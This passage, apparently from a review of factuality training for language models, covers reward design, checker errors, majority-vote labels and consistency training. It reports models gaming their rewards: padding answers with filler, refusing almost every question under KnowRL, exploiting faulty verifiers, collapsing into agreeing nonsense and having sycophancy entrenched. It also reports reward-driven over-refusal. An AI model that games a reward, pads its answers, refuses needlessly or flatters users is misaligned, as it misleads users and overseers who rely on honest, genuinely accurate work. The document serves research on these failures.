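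The researchers found true but irrelevant claims, which they call filler, in about two fifths of the long answers (178 to 223 of 490 biographies, depending on the method). The untrained model's precision also dropped when they removed irrelevant claims, so factual training didn't introduce filler. But FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer. In a run without the relevance term, a model asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez wrote that it had no information about him, described what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality.

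The five rewards also ranked answers differently. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward. The FLAME model's answers scored below the untrained model's on FLAME's own reward, but above them on the rewards from KnowRL and FAITH. FactGRPO's reward gave the FactGRPO model the highest score, but only because every other model's answers were in the wrong format. If these rewards all measured factual fidelity, their scores should mostly agree. The researchers conclude that the rewards measure length, format or brevity instead.

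### Cheap ways to earn a factual reward

The winter question shows how a reward's design determines which shortcuts raise the score. The table gives scores for five answers on precision, on the first term in the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and on the all-or-nothing verdict, assuming the checker makes no mistakes.

| Answer | True claims, all claims | Precision | F / (T + 1) | All or nothing |
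|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt answer | 4, 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Orbit answer | 2, 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Orbit answer plus 15 facts about planets | 17, 20 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0 |
| "The Earth has seasons." | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know." | 0, 0 | none | 0 | 1 |

An answer that states a single obvious truth gets full marks for precision, so rewarding precision can make answers shorter. Adding 1 to the denominator discourages this but rewards padding, and the padded orbit answer then scores higher than the correct one. The all-or-nothing verdict removes the benefit of padding but gives full marks to an obvious truth or a refusal.

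Under that verdict, the KL penalty stops a model from always refusing. A correct answer and "I don't know" get the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model and only makes wrong answers rarer. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model gave short, uninformative answers. They also tried grading factuality from 0 to 10 instead of pass or fail, and the model learned to write in styles that the checker scored more highly.

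KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds, which is almost always the case on questions as hard as SimpleQA's. In four of the five training runs by Amatya and colleagues, refusals rose to between 97% and 100%. They stayed at 0.2% in the other run, which used both the preliminary SFT stage and the lower learning rate described in the original paper. A developer can move the threshold by changing the points. If declining earned no points and a wrong answer lost none, guessing would score higher on average whenever the model had any chance of being right.

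In DPO, the model learns the same shortcuts from the preference pairs. Leaving out doubtful claims often makes an answer more accurate, so the chosen answers tend to be shorter and the model learns to be brief. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most about 10%. Lin and colleagues discarded factual pairs whose answers differed too much in how well they followed the instructions. Both filters are easy to apply and seem worth copying, though they can't remove padding that both answers share.

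### When the checker is wrong

A checker's mistakes become label errors, and these are likely to be systematic because the same program makes them every time. Suppose one biography makes ten true claims, but four are so obscure that the checker finds no evidence for them, so it scores 60%. Another makes eight well-known true claims and two false ones, and scores 80%. The label then favours the second biography, despite its errors. Training on such labels would teach the model to avoid obscure facts.

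This kind of mistake appears to be common. Two of the researchers who ran the reproductions checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. They disagreed on about a fifth of the claims, so human judgement isn't a perfect standard either. Changing the evidence mattered even more. When the checker used the subject's Wikipedia article instead of a web search, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Training on Wikipedia checks could therefore teach a model to repeat what is in Wikipedia and leave out facts that aren't.

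The all-or-nothing reward has the opposite weakness. It penalises only contradictions, so a false claim passes when the retrieved pages don't mention the subject. A model could learn to invent details too obscure for anyone to have written about.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports on online training with GRPO against a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. After 320 sampled answers, the share that the checker accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. The starting model was already exploiting the checker in more than half its answers, so training had plenty of bad behaviour to reinforce, and a better starting model might have fared better. As with persuasive tricks, DPO on fixed pairs would teach only the errors that the labels contain.

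A developer needs a second check that fails in different ways to notice such a fall in accuracy. This check could use another source of evidence or have people read a sample of answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran VeriScore with different models in training and evaluation, but both versions split answers into claims and searched the web for support, so filler could pass both. Tian and colleagues also had people count the errors, but those people used the same Wikipedia articles as the metric.

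## Can a model's agreement with itself stand in for truth?

Many questions have no answer key, and searching for evidence about every claim takes time. A developer can instead run a consistency check, which means asking a model the same question repeatedly and seeing whether its answers agree. Tian and colleagues labelled biographies this way, and DPO on those labels made the model's biographies more accurate. But a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, and long training for agreement has made some models more consistent and less accurate.

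### Kinds of agreement

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the model answers a question several times with some randomness, and the most common final answer is selected. This is easy when a program can tell whether two final answers match, as with numbers or multiple-choice options. The winter question would need a multiple-choice version, or a way of grouping explanations by meaning. The vote counts only final answers, so how polished an explanation is doesn't affect the result.

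A developer can also reword the question, or add something irrelevant such as a user's opinion, and check that the answer stays the same.

Related answers should agree logically. If distance from the Sun caused winter, both hemispheres would have winter at the same time, so a model that gives the orbit answer and also puts Australia's summer in January has contradicted itself. Similarly, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes a method that reads these two probabilities, q and q′, from a model's internal activations with a linear probe. Training the probe minimises

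(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

The second term discourages the probe from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. With both terms added, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25, 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.13, and 1 and 0 score a perfect 0. But 0 and 1 also score 0, so a probe that has every answer backwards scores as well as one that has every answer right.

The last kind of check is whether a model keeps its answer when a user disagrees. Keeping the answer isn't always good here, because the user may be right.

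### Turning votes into preference pairs

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used majority votes to label pairs for a form of DPO. One round of their method, ScPO, goes as follows in the maths experiments:

1. Sample eight answers to each problem from the current model.
2. Count the votes for each final answer.
3. Drop the problem if the most common final answer has less than half the votes. The second round uses a stricter threshold.
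4. Take an answer with the most votes as the chosen answer and one with the fewest as the rejected answer.
5. Train on the pairs, giving more weight to those with a wide gap in votes.

The trained model then starts the next round and also becomes its reference model. With k samples, the weight and loss for a pair are

w = (votes for chosen − votes for rejected) / k

loss = −w · log σ(m) − (w / length of chosen) · log π(chosen)

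where m is the reward margin. If five of eight answers to a problem end in 12, two in 15 and one in 18, the pair sets 12 against 18 and has a weight of 0.5. The second term of the loss is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer, which helps to stop its probability from falling. Prasad and colleagues also had a model write new problems and kept those with a clear majority answer.

They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model for two rounds on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The table shows how often a single answer was right.

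| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Preference pairs from a public reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| SFT on majority answers | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| ScPO | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Preference pairs from the answer key | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Votes among the model's own answers were almost as useful as the answer key. The starting model had no instruction training, so part of every gain may come from learning to present answers properly, but that doesn't explain why ScPO beat the reward model. The reward model put more pairs in the wrong order than the votes did.

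Raising the voting threshold made the preference labels more reliable but left fewer pairs to train on. On MATH, a threshold of 10% of the votes gave 6,700 pairs, in which the chosen answers were right 18 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. A threshold of 50% left 1,800 pairs but widened this gap to 57 points, and accuracy after one round rose from 15.4% to 17.4%. At 70%, the gap was 68 points, but only 700 pairs remained and accuracy fell to 14.8%. Prasad and colleagues suspect that 700 pairs were too few. Those pairs probably also came from the easiest problems, where the model had least to learn.

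ScPO mostly teaches a model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting over several. Between the first and second training rounds, single-answer accuracy rose on both datasets, but the accuracy of a vote among eight answers fell from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH. A third round added little.

Later methods collect votes on more than one version of a question. *RobustFlow* (2025), which trains models to plan workflows for AI agents, pools votes across several versions and then uses a similar weighted DPO loss. Co-Reward, a reinforcement learning method, also collects votes on a rephrased question.

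### When a majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time. With nine independent samples, the majority answer is right 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right 27% of the time. With 99 samples, these figures become 98% and 2%. Majority voting therefore improves labels on questions the model usually gets right and worsens them on questions it usually gets wrong.

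Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the chance of a majority vote missing the model's most common answer shrinks exponentially as samples are added. But if that answer is wrong, more votes can't correct it, just as adding labellers who share a misconception can't correct a label.

For the same reason, adding votes can first raise and then lower accuracy on a mixed dataset. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. A single answer is right 65% of the time on average. Nine votes raise this to 69%, but 99 votes bring it down to 58%, and with still more votes it approaches 50%. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern in practice.

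When many answers are possible, the right one can win with well under half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. ScPO relies on this, and fails when one wrong answer is common. Suppose five of eight samples give the Earth's distance from the Sun as the cause of winter, two give a dimmer Sun, and one gives the Earth's tilt. ScPO would choose the distance answer and reject the tilt answer as the rarest. If seven samples had given distance, ScPO would have weighted the same mistake at 0.75 instead of 0.5.

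### Mistakes that samples share

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in its most likely response and in 15 further samples, so voting among those samples can't reveal it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared voting over 64 samples with a single sample on hard science questions. For small models, voting lowered expected accuracy on most of the questions, and two tests of when to vote that take little compute didn't prevent this.

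More reasoning doesn't necessarily make agreement better evidence that an answer is correct. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. The practical harm was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could change the outcome.

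Weighting the votes by the model's confidence didn't help either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Answers to which a model assigned a higher probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

Asking different models is more promising, since they are less likely to share a mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had one strong model write 12 candidate answers to each question, then used agreement among several models to choose one. This beat the strong model's own majority vote on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. All the models shared some errors, which limited the accuracy of their consensus.

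### What happens when training continues

ScPO stopped after two rounds. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) applies the same idea continuously. It trains the model on unlabelled test questions, giving each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the model's current majority answer and 0 otherwise. The model can end up more accurate than its original majority vote.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with almost the same reward. On two datasets, it did about as well at its peak as a model trained on the answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 maths problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as agreement rose sharply. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns a perfect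 reward because all the samples agree.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise and fall with five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. Tuning delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

They also show why the starting majority matters so much. If a share p of the model's answers match the majority, the optimal policy for the voting reward raises that share to

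p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With beta at 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. A real training step moves only part of the way, but if the majority answer stays the same and keeps gaining, its share approaches 100%, whether it is right or wrong. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this in that analysis because the penalty in each round is measured from the latest model. ScPO also resets its reference model this way, so it could drift similarly over many rounds.

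The danger also depends on the amount of data. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. They attribute this to a model's ability to memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. In one test, they used 32 problems where the initial majority was almost always wrong. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, but its accuracy on separate maths tests still rose. A benchmark gain therefore doesn't prove that the labels were right.

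Shafayat and colleagues had some success with three remedies. A small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably. Computing the majority answers once, from the starting model, and keeping them fixed made training more stable with similar accuracy. Ordinary DPO also uses fixed labels, so it should be less prone to this kind of collapse.

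Other researchers reward rare answers so that the right one doesn't disappear from the samples. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, show that a large enough bonus prevents collapse. In a test on maths problems, the bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but made single answers less accurate. They also prove that encouraging all answers equally can't correct a wrong majority, since it leaves the answers in the same order. The method in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects some popular mistakes by checking answers with an outside tool.

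Wang and colleagues tested voting labels with online DPO, sampling 32 answers to each question. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, adapts Dr. DPO to make gentler updates on questions where the vote is close. It raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a set of maths questions from 53.6% to 64.7%, while TTRL lowered it to 46.0%.

PC-Dr.DPO reportedly matched or beat the best of three reinforcement learning methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Those 24 include two in which all four methods collapsed. TTRL and Co-Reward each collapsed in three of the 30, so DPO was only slightly more stable by this measure, and rephrasing the questions didn't reliably prevent collapse.

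### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation, the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), looks for agreement across a whole dataset instead of within one question. It searches for the set of labels that a pretrained model finds easiest to predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as a sum over examples, which in simpler notation is

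sum of log P(label of this example | all the other labelled examples)

If every example had the same label, each would be easy to predict, so the method also imposes simple logical constraints.

The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, with reinforcement learning as the last stage. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained on production-quality human labels, doing better at chat and safety but worse at maths and code. This is impressive for a general assistant, whose answers can't be judged by a simple vote.

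The method finds a pattern that the model already recognises, and that pattern may not be truth. Labels that always marked the more polished answer would also predict one another well. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests such methods on data with prominent features other than truth, and on unbalanced data. It proposes looking for several patterns instead of one, or adding easy questions with known answers to rule out the wrong patterns.

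### Standing firm and accepting corrections

A model is unreliable if it gives up correct answers whenever a user objects, or if it never admits a mistake. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested for both failures in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, using a framework called DuET-PD. They used 2,246 multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge and safety, half of them for training. Over three turns, a simulated user argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if the first was wrong.

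They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two datasets. In the "resist" data, the chosen replies rejected misleading arguments and kept the correct answer. The "holistic" data added pairs whose chosen replies accepted valid corrections. GPT-4o-mini wrote the ideal replies, and the answer keys determined which answer was correct, so these labels came from outside the model. The table shows the results after three turns of pushback.

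| Model | Accepted corrections, knowledge | Gave up right answers, knowledge | Accepted corrections, safety | Gave up right answers, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Told to be cautious | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Resist DPO | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Holistic DPO | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

After Resist DPO, the model almost never changed its answer on safety questions, whether the user was right or wrong. An earlier paper, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), had found that training only for resistance caused the same problem.

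Holistic DPO worked well on safety but much less well on knowledge, where the model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers. This is probably because the model often couldn't distinguish right users from wrong ones. It initially answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 72% of the safety questions, and both helpful and misleading users opened by asserting that their answer was correct.

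The best model therefore depends on how many of its users are well informed. If well-informed users object only when the model is wrong, and misinformed users only when it is right, the published accuracies imply that the original model would do best on the knowledge questions when more than about 60% of users are well informed. Holistic DPO would do best between about 34% and 60%, and resist DPO below about 34%. On safety questions, holistic DPO would do best above about 66% and resist DPO below that, and the original model would never do best.

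### Training a model to ignore a user's opinion

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a model's own answers as training targets in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They asked the model a plain question, then repeated it with a user's preference for a wrong option added, and trained the model to give its original answer. One version used SFT on that answer, and another trained the model's internal activations to match those for the plain question. Both reduced sycophancy about equally in Gemma and Gemini models, and the SFT version did so without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions.

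They also tried DPO, with the answer to the plain question as the chosen answer and the answer influenced by the user as the rejected one. It was extremely effective on the smallest, 2-billion-parameter model but did worst of all the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results from small models may therefore be a poor guide to how well DPO works on larger ones.

This training can only protect answers that the model already gets right. If the model gives the orbit answer to the plain winter question, the orbit answer becomes the target. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) identifies a related problem, which is that a model can learn to ignore hints without learning which ones are worth following.

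Consistency training can also strengthen bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models deliberately given one of four kinds of bad behaviour. It suppressed some unstable behaviours, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, but amplified others, especially sycophancy. This needn't conflict with the results of Irpan and colleagues, whose targets came from questions that contained no user opinion. If a model flatters people however they phrase a question, making its answers more consistent will reinforce the flattery. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and to test the model for bad behaviour again afterwards.
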